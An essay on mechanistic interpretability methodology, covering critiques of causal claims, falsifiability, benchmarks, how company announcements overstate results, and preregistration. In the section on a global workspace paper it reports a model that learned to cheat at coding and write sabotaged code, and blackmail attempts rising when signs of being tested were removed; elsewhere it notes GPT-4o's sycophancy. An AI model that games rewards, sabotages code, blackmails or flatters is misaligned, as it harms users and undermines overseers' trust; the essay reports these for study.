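Practitioners reply that their work differs from heatmaps and probes because they intervene on the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this part of their definition of the field, which requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable. Philosophers of science go further in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, urging explainable AI researchers to adopt the mechanistic approach on the grounds that methods tailored to single contexts can't predict how a system will respond to new inputs.

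Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that newer studies of attention patterns more often include causal validation. But they also observe that research labelled mechanistic rarely refers to causality, and that many people now use the label for any inspection of a network's internals. NLP researchers had also run interventions. In 2019, Elena Voita and colleagues reported a causal relationship between attention heads and syntax. Many early studies of single neurons also included ablations.

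Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who began his career in linguistics, suggests a better way to divide the work, by asking which conclusions a method supports when it is used in a particular way. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his line-by-line annotations to a song he wrote mocking both SAEs and causal methods, he argues that researchers can use almost any method causally. A probe is a standard correlational tool, for example, but a researcher can also add its weight vector to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

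By that test, the objection is only partly out of date. Researchers now run random baselines and check for dormant pathways. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) still lists findings that don't generalise and causal interpretations that go beyond the evidence as recurring pitfalls.

### A field defined by its members

Saphra and Wiegreffe's own complaint is about the word "mechanistic". In its strict sense, it describes research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network turns an input into an output. More loosely, it covers any study of a network's internals. People also use it for a particular community's work, or for interpretability research in general. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wondered whether the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network".

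Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most interpretability research concerned images and relied on saliency maps. Studying circuits was new in image research but less new in NLP, where researchers were already relating model behaviour to attention heads, neurons and layers. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, drawn by the argument that understanding AI systems might prevent a catastrophe. Until the middle of 2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, so many NLP researchers didn't know it existed.

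As a result, some credit went to the wrong papers. Nanda's popular 2022 guide attributed activation patching to the paper that introduced ROME, although Jesse Vig and colleagues and Atticus Geiger and colleagues had each published the technique in 2020. The guide also classed patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not ROME, which uses it. Potts adds the case of SPINE, a sparse autoencoder that NLP researchers used in 2017 to find readable features in word vectors. SPINE built on course notes that Andrew Ng wrote in 2011.

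Forgetting what a method's inventors learned about its faults does more harm than failing to credit them. Potts also thinks that criticism gets more attention when it comes from inside the community. By his account, many people treated SAEs as the whole of interpretability from May 2024 until March 2025, and negative evaluations had little effect until influential SAE researchers began to voice doubts. He has a stake in the dispute, since he helped develop a rival method and a benchmark on which SAEs did badly.

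In their defence, the newcomers did find new things. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads do, whereas the account of induction heads explains how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with making interpretability popular, and say many NLP researchers have adopted its label as a result. The NLP side also contributed to the separation, because its main professional association had rules on preprints that discouraged some people from submitting there until it changed them.

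The two groups have grown closer and now invite each other's members to speak at workshops. But Saphra and Wiegreffe found in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability researchers were still submitting more to general machine learning conferences than to specialised NLP venues with similar aims.

### Claims that cannot fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that interpretability researchers too often relied on intuition and striking pictures instead of falsifiable claims, meaning claims that some possible observation could show to be wrong. They advised researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

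Leavitt and Morcos's main example was the neuron that responds to one class of image, such as cats. Such neurons are easy to find and describe. But when researchers ablated neurons one at a time, the selective ones were no more important than the ones that were hard to interpret. Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. The penalty did little harm to performance, and some networks performed better.

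They then showed how to improve a claim in stages.

| Strength | Claim | Why it is weak or strong |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function. | Nobody can test a word as vague as "foundation". |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. | It could fail, but finding some such neurons means little without a baseline. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. | It predicts the result of a causal experiment. |
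| Strong | Ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing those directions should do more damage. | It pits two explanations against each other. |

The hypothetical researcher's claim that her attention head tracks the subject was about average by this standard, and it passed the ablation test. To make the claim strong, she would have had to name the rival claim that the head tracks the first noun, then test both on a sentence in which the subject comes after another noun.

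Leavitt and Morcos were a little harsh to include *Zoom In* among the works they criticised, since Olah and colleagues had meant their claims about circuits to be falsifiable. Olah and Jermyn's later argument is also a fair reply, since a researcher can't test a rival explanation she hasn't thought of. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Leavitt and Morcos called intuition an indispensable first step.

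The field now accepts that explanations should be falsifiable, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this requirement in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. It is harder to judge whether researchers try to falsify their explanations in practice, because the 2026 audit that found no falsifying tests covered only ten hand-picked papers.

### Unclear concepts

"Foundation" is an unclear word, and some philosophers think unclear words are the deeper problem. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) examine the word "feature" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and for something in the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and the thing it represents the content. A researcher who reports a "feature for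 deception" may have shown that a direction exists without having shown that it represents deception, which requires different evidence.

Research on lie detection shows how a conceptual objection can lead to a better experiment. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Two philosophers, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, tested the probes and found that many had learned features that correlated with truth in the training data but didn't carry over well to other contexts. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Partly in response, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new datasets and intervened along the directions their probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

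Williams and colleagues also reject the search for one true way of dividing a network into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they point to biologists, who study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which level is the real one. This is sensible, and it fits the dispute over permutation networks, where the neurons could be described correctly using either cosets or matrices. But if a decomposition only has to be useful, its author can answer any failed prediction by saying that it was meant for something else. Researchers who take this view therefore need to state the purpose before they run the test.

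Williams and colleagues, most of whom work in a philosophy department, answer the possible objection that interpretability researchers can sort out their own concepts. They say that doing this well takes training and that outsiders find it easier to question a field's assumptions. Their best evidence is that Levinstein and Herrmann ran experiments instead of only commenting on them. The field has not settled the question and still has no agreed definition of a feature.

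### Just-so stories

One AI safety researcher, who admits to a reputation as a "skeptic/hater" of mechanistic interpretability, wrote on LessWrong that much of the early work seemed to be "just-so stories", explanations that fit the facts but that nobody has tested. Jain and Wallace had used the same phrase about heatmaps. The researcher added that colleagues considered the problem solved from the circuits work onwards, and agreed that the work had definitely improved.

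Setting a curve detector's weights by hand is a proper test, so the improvement is real. But a merely plausible explanation can also pass causal tests, as the matrix account of the permutation networks did.

Potts describes how researchers' stories can get into work on SAEs, which supposedly discover features without guidance. Researchers have hunches about which features should appear. If those features don't appear, they adjust the set-up and train again, gradually steering the method towards what they expected. The training penalty won't necessarily correct this. The usual penalty is the same for one feature with a strength of 4 as for two features with strengths of 2 that together reconstruct the same activation, though a reader might describe the two versions quite differently.

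The label that a language model writes for a feature adds another layer of interpretation. Potts points out that a label which correctly predicts when the feature is active identifies the pattern, but doesn't guarantee that a reader understands the feature. This part of the sceptic's objection still stands. Researchers could reduce the problem by writing down which features they expect before training and reporting how many times they trained.

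### Demonstrations and engineering tests

In 2023 Stephen Casper argued in a series of Alignment Forum posts that interpretability research had not produced competitive practical tools, and that practitioners rarely used the ones it had. He blamed a lack of engineering rigour, saying that researchers demonstrated methods on toy problems of their own choosing instead of testing whether the methods beat the alternatives at a useful job.

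Golden Gate Claude is a good example of what he meant, though it came a year later. Anthropic amplified SAE features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began to mention the bridge in all its answers. Potts notes that the original work didn't compare this with telling the model to talk about the bridge. He and his colleagues later built AxBench, a benchmark for steering. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and no method that edits internal representations beat prompting at the basic version of the task. A later paper by other researchers argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

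Olah and Jermyn worried that fixed metrics would stop a young field from exploring, and Potts shares the worry. But he thinks that a field without benchmarks favours groups that are already famous. An unknown researcher with an odd idea can get a hearing by doing well on a shared test, whereas Anthropic gets attention for whatever it publishes. His team made AxBench in a few months with little money, so he sees no reason why a large company couldn't produce new benchmarks while it explores. Potts admits to some sour grapes, but the argument is good. The cost of research strengthens it, since he estimates that repeating the training of Gemma Scope, Google's large collection of SAEs, would take at least $210,000 of computing.

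Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also gives the best general reply to Casper's complaint. He lists cases in which understanding a network led to a better one, and says he could list many more. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for visualising image classifiers to design one that set a new standard. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. However, Potts counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, and critics who share Casper's complaint could accept all of his examples without thinking any better of circuits or SAEs.

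Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety. He discusses the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations helped. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects this kind of testing to fail eventually as the stakes rise.

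The field has taken up the engineering objection more fully than the others. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on safety problems, measuring its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. Potts thinks this suits a team whose aim is safety, but regrets that the announcement made people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole. He says researchers had given full reverse engineering only about four years, and that it might take 40, or even 400.

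Engineering tests can't replace tests of the explanation itself, as the misreading of ROME's successful edits showed.

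## What changes between the paper and the public announcement?

Far more people read a company's announcement of a finding than the paper behind it. Anthropic's announcements of its interpretability research link to the papers, and their individual sentences are mostly accurate, but a reader can still believe more than the researchers showed.

### A bridge and a microscope

In May 2024 Anthropic reported training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to the altered model, Golden Gate Claude, for a day, and people enjoyed sharing its answers.

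The demonstration showed that a single direction in activation space can strongly affect what a model talks about. It didn't show how Claude uses that direction in ordinary conversation, because it held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, a level the network never reaches by itself. Nor did it show that the researchers understood the rest of the model. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The best evidence that the feature represented the bridge was its response across languages and pictures, but users of the chatbot saw only a model that kept mentioning the bridge.

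Anthropic said in its announcement that it had found only a small part of the concepts the model had learned, but that caveat is harder to remember than the chatbot or the announcement's title, "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model".

In March 2025 Anthropic announced its work on attribution graphs under the title "Tracing the thoughts of a large language model". It acknowledged, as in the papers, that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that some of what it revealed might be an artefact of the tools, and that each prompt took hours of human effort. But it left out the method's success rate of about a quarter, and it wrote that Claude plans many words ahead without adding that the team had found such plans in only about half of the poems.

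Some practitioners have corrected the public impression of their own methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released a large collection of sparse autoencoders, but in March 2025 it reported that simple linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests unlike those in the training data. The team put "Negative Results" in the report's title.

### The global workspace paper

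*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) makes a bolder comparison, between a language model and the brain. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain consists of many specialised systems working separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a similar workspace in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5.

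They started from activations that a model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation at one position changes the network's final activations there and at later positions. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*, and read any activation *h* as

softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

Here *norm* rescales the vector, *W* is the model's matrix for turning final activations into a logit for every token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to say now or later. The tool is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, because *J* is a Jacobian.

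The lens gives each token its own direction at each layer. J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations.

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers then swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the activation, Claude answered 6. On 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the right new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The spider swap might have worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the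 answers, as expected if the model works out the animal first.

They also split the representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which held about 6 or 7 per cent of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part brought the target word into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

In another test, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages, which is good evidence that the model uses these directions for some tasks but not others.

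### From the paper to the post to the news

Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), keeps the most important caveat, that the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences. It also explains that the lens is imperfect and finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Axios repeated the caveat about experience in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), writing that Anthropic "hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything". The article also notes that the paper uses the word "conscious" over 200 times.

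Smaller qualifications did worse.

| Experiment | What the researchers reported | What Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping one concept for another across several questions | 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength | Swapping France for China changed all four answers |
| Removing signs that the model recognised a test | Attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs | The model threatened blackmail "some of the time" |
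| Suppressing the J-space | Removed the ten strongest directions at each position, in a band of layers | "deleting the J-space entirely" |
| Telling the model not to think of something | "Damn" appeared in the lens, but perhaps because of the instruction and not the failure | Claude "seems to notice when its control fails" |

The France example is real, but a reader who sees four successes out of four will expect such swaps to usually work. At normal strength they worked 40 per cent of the time. Countries were the most reliable category, and number words did poorly. Gurnee and colleagues found that failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. This may mean that the model handles some concepts elsewhere, or that the lens gives the wrong direction for them.

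Anthropic's phrase "some of the time" could describe almost any rate, and here it meant 7 per cent. In the large majority of runs the model still refused, often saying that blackmail is wrong. Anthropic also wrote that the unaltered Sonnet 4.5 "never" attempts blackmail, but zero attempts in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7 per cent.

The third row is closer to an error. A typical position has about 25 active J-space directions, so removing ten leaves many in place. Anthropic said in the same sentence that it had removed the "most active contents", but readers will remember the word "entirely".

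The description of one model changed at each step. The researchers had examined a model that other Anthropic staff had trained on documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks and then rewarded in coding environments. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in wider ways that nobody had directly trained. In its post, Anthropic wrote that training had "led it to write subtly sabotaged code". In the version that Axios quoted, the model was "secretly trained to sabotage code", and words such as "fraud" appeared in its J-space during ordinary coding. Readers weren't told that those words were already there after the model had trained on the documents, before any rewards for cheating, so they may partly reflect the content of the documents and not a plan to sabotage anything.

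### Words that make extra claims

The borrowed term "workspace" brings with it its meaning in neuroscience, where a workspace connects specialised modules through loops that keep signals circulating, and information enters it abruptly. Gurnee and colleagues wrote that they "do not claim that language models reproduce the full architecture" of the theory. They had no evidence of separate modules, and a transformer has no loops within a single pass. Anthropic explained the lack of loops to the public, but not the lack of evidence for separate modules.

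Ordinary verbs can also make a finding sound more certain than it is. In its video, which Axios quoted, Anthropic said, "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us." A more literal account is that an activation has a component along a direction that usually makes the model more likely to write "fake". This is duller, but it makes clear that the word is an estimate that someone still has to interpret. "Not telling us" also suggests concealment, although most of what any network computes never reaches its output.

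The video's sentence also overstates the researchers' confidence. They couldn't make sense of some lists of words, and warned that the lens might miss a plan whose main idea had no single-token name, or if the behaviour had become automatic. They declined to claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to detect misaligned plans.

### What outsiders made of it

Anthropic published invited responses from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the modern version of global workspace theory, called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They also objected that the researchers had not fully demonstrated ignition, the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace.

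Before publication, Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment on this. They gave the model blends of two country names, such as 60 per cent one and 40 per cent the other. In early layers the activation followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network it jumped to one country or the other. So the commentary served partly as peer review before the result was public. Dehaene and Naccache do have an interest in a finding that supports their theory, and they disclosed that Claude had helped with the first draft of their text.

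Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, called the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability had produced. But they found the case for a workspace inconclusive, arguing that it isn't clear what "broadcasting" would mean without separate modules to broadcast to. They thought the results should only modestly raise anyone's estimate of how likely it is that such models have experiences.

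Neel Nanda split the work into four claims. He was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the J-lens is a good way of finding it. He was somewhat persuaded that the lens would be useful in safety audits, mostly for suggesting hypotheses. He gave no strong opinion on the fourth claim, the analogy with a global workspace, which he called the least interesting of the four even though it was the one in the title.

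Nanda doubted the blackmail result in particular, because removing the directions for "fake" and "test" may simply stop the model from writing those words in its reasoning, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expected some real effect.

His team also repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He wrote in his summary that the core claims had replicated, but the detailed results were more mixed. The multilingual tests worked, and instructing the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of the team's own errors or the weaker model. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so the team couldn't rule out the explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had tested for in Claude. Someone who read only the summary would have missed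 this, so the problem isn't confined to companies.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objected to the whole approach, calling the J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and complaining that press releases and research were becoming harder to tell apart. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force for one of the five properties that the researchers tested. They had looked for representations that the model could put into words, so they were bound to find some that it could report. But the method did not guarantee that swapping "spider" for "ant" would change the model's answer about legs, so that experiment could have failed.

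Hugging Face's *J-Space* replied that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Ojha, in *Mind the J-Space*, thought that the researchers had drawn the right distinction between experience and access to information, but predicted that "it will not save them from the discourse".

### The case for vivid announcements

These changes can reasonably be defended. A good demonstration can attract researchers and funding to a young field, and Golden Gate Claude introduced steering to people who would never have read a paper about it. Anthropic didn't hide the qualifications in 2026. It linked to the paper, released code, helped set up a public demonstration on open models and published criticism alongside the announcement. Nanda found that a coding agent could reproduce the method fairly well from the paper, and that 25 prompts were enough to build a working lens. The neuroscience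 contributed vocabulary and also suggested the experiment with blended country names.

But readers see a caveat in a linked paper only if they follow the link. Most of the missing qualifications would also have added very little length. "In 13 of 180 runs" is one word longer than "some of the time", and the result would have been just as interesting to a prospective researcher or funder.

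## Can a project be fast first and strict afterwards?

A researcher who shares a quick result with a clear caveat still has to find out whether it is true. Many people on both sides of the argument would let her explore freely at first and test strictly later. But data that suggested a hypothesis can't also test it, and researchers often don't notice when they have moved from exploring to testing.

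### Why the same data can't do both jobs

The worst failure in exploratory work is missing something, whereas in confirmatory work it is accepting something false. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) point out in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* that researchers don't normally treat a p-value from exploratory work as evidence for or against a hypothesis. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes the circular case, in which a researcher runs many tests on a dataset, turns the relationship she finds into a hypothesis and "tests" it on the same data.

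Suppose the invented researcher tries 20 steering directions that are meant to make a model more polite, and none of them works. For each direction she counts how many of 100 answers become politer, which should be about 50 if the direction is useless. The best of the 20 will score about 59 by luck. A single useless direction would score 59 or more only about 4 per cent of the time, so the result looks significant. If she retests the best direction on the same 100 prompts, she will get 59 again, but on 100 new prompts she should expect 50.

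A researcher who knows she made 20 comparisons can correct for them. After a week of changing the layer, the prompts and the measure as she went along, she would have no idea how many she had made, but she could still test the finding on new prompts.

Machine learning researchers already have a routine for this. They fit models on a training set, choose between them on a validation set, and measure the chosen model's performance once on a separate test set. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) describe how this routine breaks down when a researcher gets a disappointing test score, adjusts the model and tests again, which biases the new score upwards.

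The choice of question can also make a result look better than it is. Hofman and colleagues discuss attempts to predict how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right nearly 100 per cent of the time, because very few posts get that many, but one that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35 per cent of the variance. A researcher who tries both may publish only the first result, even if she never misuses the test set.

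### How the standard rises during a project

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda divides a project into four stages. During ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. During exploration, she learns as much about it as she can, often without a hypothesis. Understanding begins when she has hypotheses she can write down and some idea of what evidence would disprove them. During distillation, she reduces her findings to a few claims and makes a case for each.

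A researcher needs more evidence as her project progresses. Nanda thinks that believing something false for a while does little harm during exploration, as long as she moves quickly and keeps trying to disprove it. He worries more that she will become attached to one or two ideas, and says she should normally assume that the right explanation is probably one she hasn't thought of yet.

At the understanding stage, a researcher has to convince herself, which takes numbers, strong baselines and a search for other explanations. At the distillation stage, she has to convince a sceptic who has seen none of the earlier work, so the standard is higher. If her case fails, she goes back a stage or two, which Nanda considers normal.

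Neel Nanda advises researchers to choose experiments by how much information they expect to gain per unit of time. Early in a project, this favours rough experiments that could quickly show an idea is hopeless. Later, a researcher may know enough to justify a slow experiment that settles the question. In The Inside View's 2023 interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said that fairly undirected exploration had been his most productive way of working, ahead of trying to confirm or disprove his guesses.

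Although he favours speed, he judges published work strictly. He estimates that at least half of papers are "basically useless due to insufficient skepticism", and says he often dismisses a paper because its authors didn't test a simple, boring explanation for their results. His estimate is an experienced reader's impression rather than a count, and a paper can be useless without being false.

A researcher can use the stages to judge how much evidence she needs for her own next step, but they are less useful for deciding when to tell other people. Nanda accepts an unpolished blog post if its evidence is strong enough to inform somebody's opinion. The invented researcher's attention pattern would probably not be enough on its own, so Nanda's standard is stricter for sharing than for exploring.

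### Held-out prompts and new seeds

Held-out prompts suit open-ended work best, because a researcher can set them aside on the first day without knowing what she will use them to test. Text is easy to get, so she can keep back half of her prompts.

However, the held-out data may not be as new as it looks. *Statistical Suggestions for Mech Interp Research and Beyond*, a post by a psychologist working on interpretability, describes a classifier trained on a small model's answers to 50 questions, which contained over 10,000 tokens. The classifier had to tell from one token's activations which answer the token came from. It was right on more than 90 per cent of held-out tokens from the same answers, when chance was about 2 per cent.

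Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so most of the held-out tokens had near-copies in the training data. A probe meant to detect whether the model will answer correctly could score well in the same way, by recognising each answer and memorising whether it was right. Holding out whole answers can prevent this, but no such split would have exposed the invented researcher's mistake about the first noun.

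The same post recommends collecting more data when a p-value falls between 0.01 and 0.05. In psychology, 74 per cent of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less held up when others repeated them, compared with 28 per cent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Extra data is usually easy to collect in interpretability, so this is good advice. But if a researcher found an effect by searching, she should test it on the new data alone, because combining the old and new data would keep any lucky results from the search.

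A researcher studying a toy network may already have tried every possible input, but she can get new data by training another network from a different random seed. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies which rules survive a model's training, reserved three seeds for this purpose. The researchers trained these networks but did not evaluate or plot them, and kept them to test predictions they had already registered. Readers therefore can't yet know whether those predictions hold.

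### Writing the prediction down

Once a researcher has a hypothesis, she can write down what she expects and what would count as failure. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors that language models make in mathematics. For each model, the researchers committed to version control a file that fixed the data split, the layers to test and a numerical pass mark for each of six predictions. They used the held-out data once and also reported the predictions that failed. They took these steps because if you "measure enough things", "something will look like steering".

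Writing down a prediction makes it harder to claim later that a surprising result was expected. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) set out to show that a geometric property of a Gemma model is concentrated in the planes of active sparse autoencoder features. It found the opposite, and the author reported this as a reversal of the original prediction. Without the earlier record, readers would have had more reason to suspect that the author had adjusted the analysis until it produced a surprising result.

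Version control shows when a researcher recorded a prediction, but not whether she had already run the experiment. In a clinical trial, researchers can register their plan before they treat the first patient. An interpretability experiment may take only two minutes, so nobody would know if she had tried it beforehand. Private records give readers even less evidence. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), on evaluating language models, acknowledges that its registration was internal and relies on reporting every result for its credibility.

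Making a prediction before collecting the evidence stops a researcher from fitting her theory to the data, but a rival theory may predict the same data. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda recalls that he worked out the matrix algorithm for the permutation networks before his team had its main evidence, and felt very confident in it. The evidence matched his prediction, but later work explained the networks differently.

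A colleague assigned to refute the result may find that rival explanation. If a colleague had spent an afternoon trying to write sentences that contradicted the hypothetical researcher's description of her attention head, he would very likely have tried one whose subject wasn't the first noun. A colleague can also help before there is a definite hypothesis, by suggesting other explanations for a plot.

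A colleague may share the researcher's assumptions, especially if they work in the same group. Stander and colleagues thought of cosets after plotting the raw inputs to individual neurons, and someone who only argued about the ablations might never have made those plots. Nanda therefore also recommends repeating important experiments with a different method, ideally for at least three-quarters of those worth mentioning in the paper.

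### Preregistration in psychology and machine learning

Researchers preregister a study by posting their hypotheses, design and planned analysis in a public, time-stamped record before they begin. Some journals also offer registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before any results exist. Søgaard and colleagues trace the modern practice to a parapsychology journal, whose editor introduced it in the 1970s to make the field's experiments more rigorous.

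In psychology, preregistered studies get fewer positive results. *Preregistration in practice* summarises three comparisons. In one, 44 per cent of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. The other two found smaller gaps, of 64 against 79 per cent and 48 against 66 per cent. In one of those two, the median effect was 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others. This suggests that the ordinary literature overstates its successes. But researchers choose which studies to preregister, and may do it more often when they doubt the hypothesis, so we can't attribute the whole difference to preregistration.

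Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration less. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer proposed it for language processing in *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) and recommended registered reports as a basis for slower science. Two machine learning conferences held workshops on preregistration, in 2019 and 2021, but by early 2023 Søgaard and colleagues could find no resulting change in practice.

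Hofman and colleagues designed a lighter version with two steps. The researcher records the question, the measures and the baselines before training any model, then completes a second form before using the test set. She can check the data beforehand for problems such as missing values, but can't look at how the features relate to the outcome. When machine learning researchers tried the form on a practice problem, several might have reported biased scores if they hadn't followed it.

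Søgaard and colleagues discuss objections to preregistration in a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic says that many projects start because researchers want to see what a model does, and that nobody could have listed the interesting findings in advance. The other replies that such work is exploratory and doesn't need to be registered. The sceptic also worries that registration will become a badge of honour, and that supervisors will push students towards safe, predictable studies.

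He also objects that researchers in language processing keep reusing the same datasets, so they could rarely register a study before its data existed. This matters less in interpretability, where a researcher can write new prompts in an afternoon. Reused models are more of a problem, because anyone who forms a hypothesis about GPT-2 small has probably read a dozen papers about it. A different model would provide a better test.

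For work without hypotheses, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* suggests registering only the planned processing and analysis steps. This would limit the choices a researcher can make after seeing the data, but it would also interfere with the free exploration that Olah and Jermyn defend for a young field. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration isn't necessary for valid statistical inference. A researcher who reports everything she tried can account for those attempts in her statistics, but this is hard after months of exploring.

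Exploring first and registering hypotheses afterwards suits interpretability best. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), on how small language models work out what words refer to, began with a pilot. The researchers then registered four hypotheses and reported those results before any exploratory analysis. One hypothesis had to reach statistical significance in all nine training set-ups, which is a strict requirement. If the set-ups were independent, a real effect with a 90 per cent chance of passing in each would pass in all nine only 39 per cent of the time.

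Three 2026 papers outside interpretability report a score for their own predictions: the paper on evaluating language models; *LawKAN*, on a new type of network layer; and *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, on merging models.

| Paper | Predictions | Held | Failed | Mixed or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LawKAN* | 130 | 83 | 29 | 18 |
| *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
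| *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

These success rates range from 20 to 64 per cent. They depend on how bold each prediction was, and the researchers judged their own predictions. Even so, readers used to papers in which everything worked can learn something from the rates about how often researchers guess wrong.

Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers use any of these tools. The preregistered studies described here all date from 2026, and none is among the field's best-known work. Milder precautions do appear in prominent papers. For example, Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies early.

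### A hundred hypotheses

A simple model with invented numbers helps compare the different orders of work. Suppose a group has 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. A quick test takes one day and a strict test takes ten. Both catch 90 per cent of the true hypotheses, but the quick test wrongly passes 30 per cent of the false ones and the strict test only 5 per cent.

| Approach | Days | True findings | False findings | Share false (%) |
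|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test only | 100 | 18 | 24 | 57 |
| Strict test only | 1,000 | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| Quick, then strict | 520 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 7 |

In the last row, 18 true and 24 false hypotheses pass the quick test. The group then spends 420 days testing those 42 strictly, which brings the total to 520 days and leaves 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 true and 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false hypotheses. With only strict tests, it would have checked 52 hypotheses in 520 days and found about 9 true ones.

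The model can also be used to calculate Nanda's information per unit of time. The uncertainty that a test removes is measured in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. On these figures, the quick test removes about 0.18 bits on average and the strict test about 0.44. The strict test takes ten times as long, so the quick test gives about four times as much information per day. Once a hypothesis has passed the quick test, it has a 43 per cent chance of being true. The strict test then removes about 0.61 bits, so this is a better time to run it than at the start.

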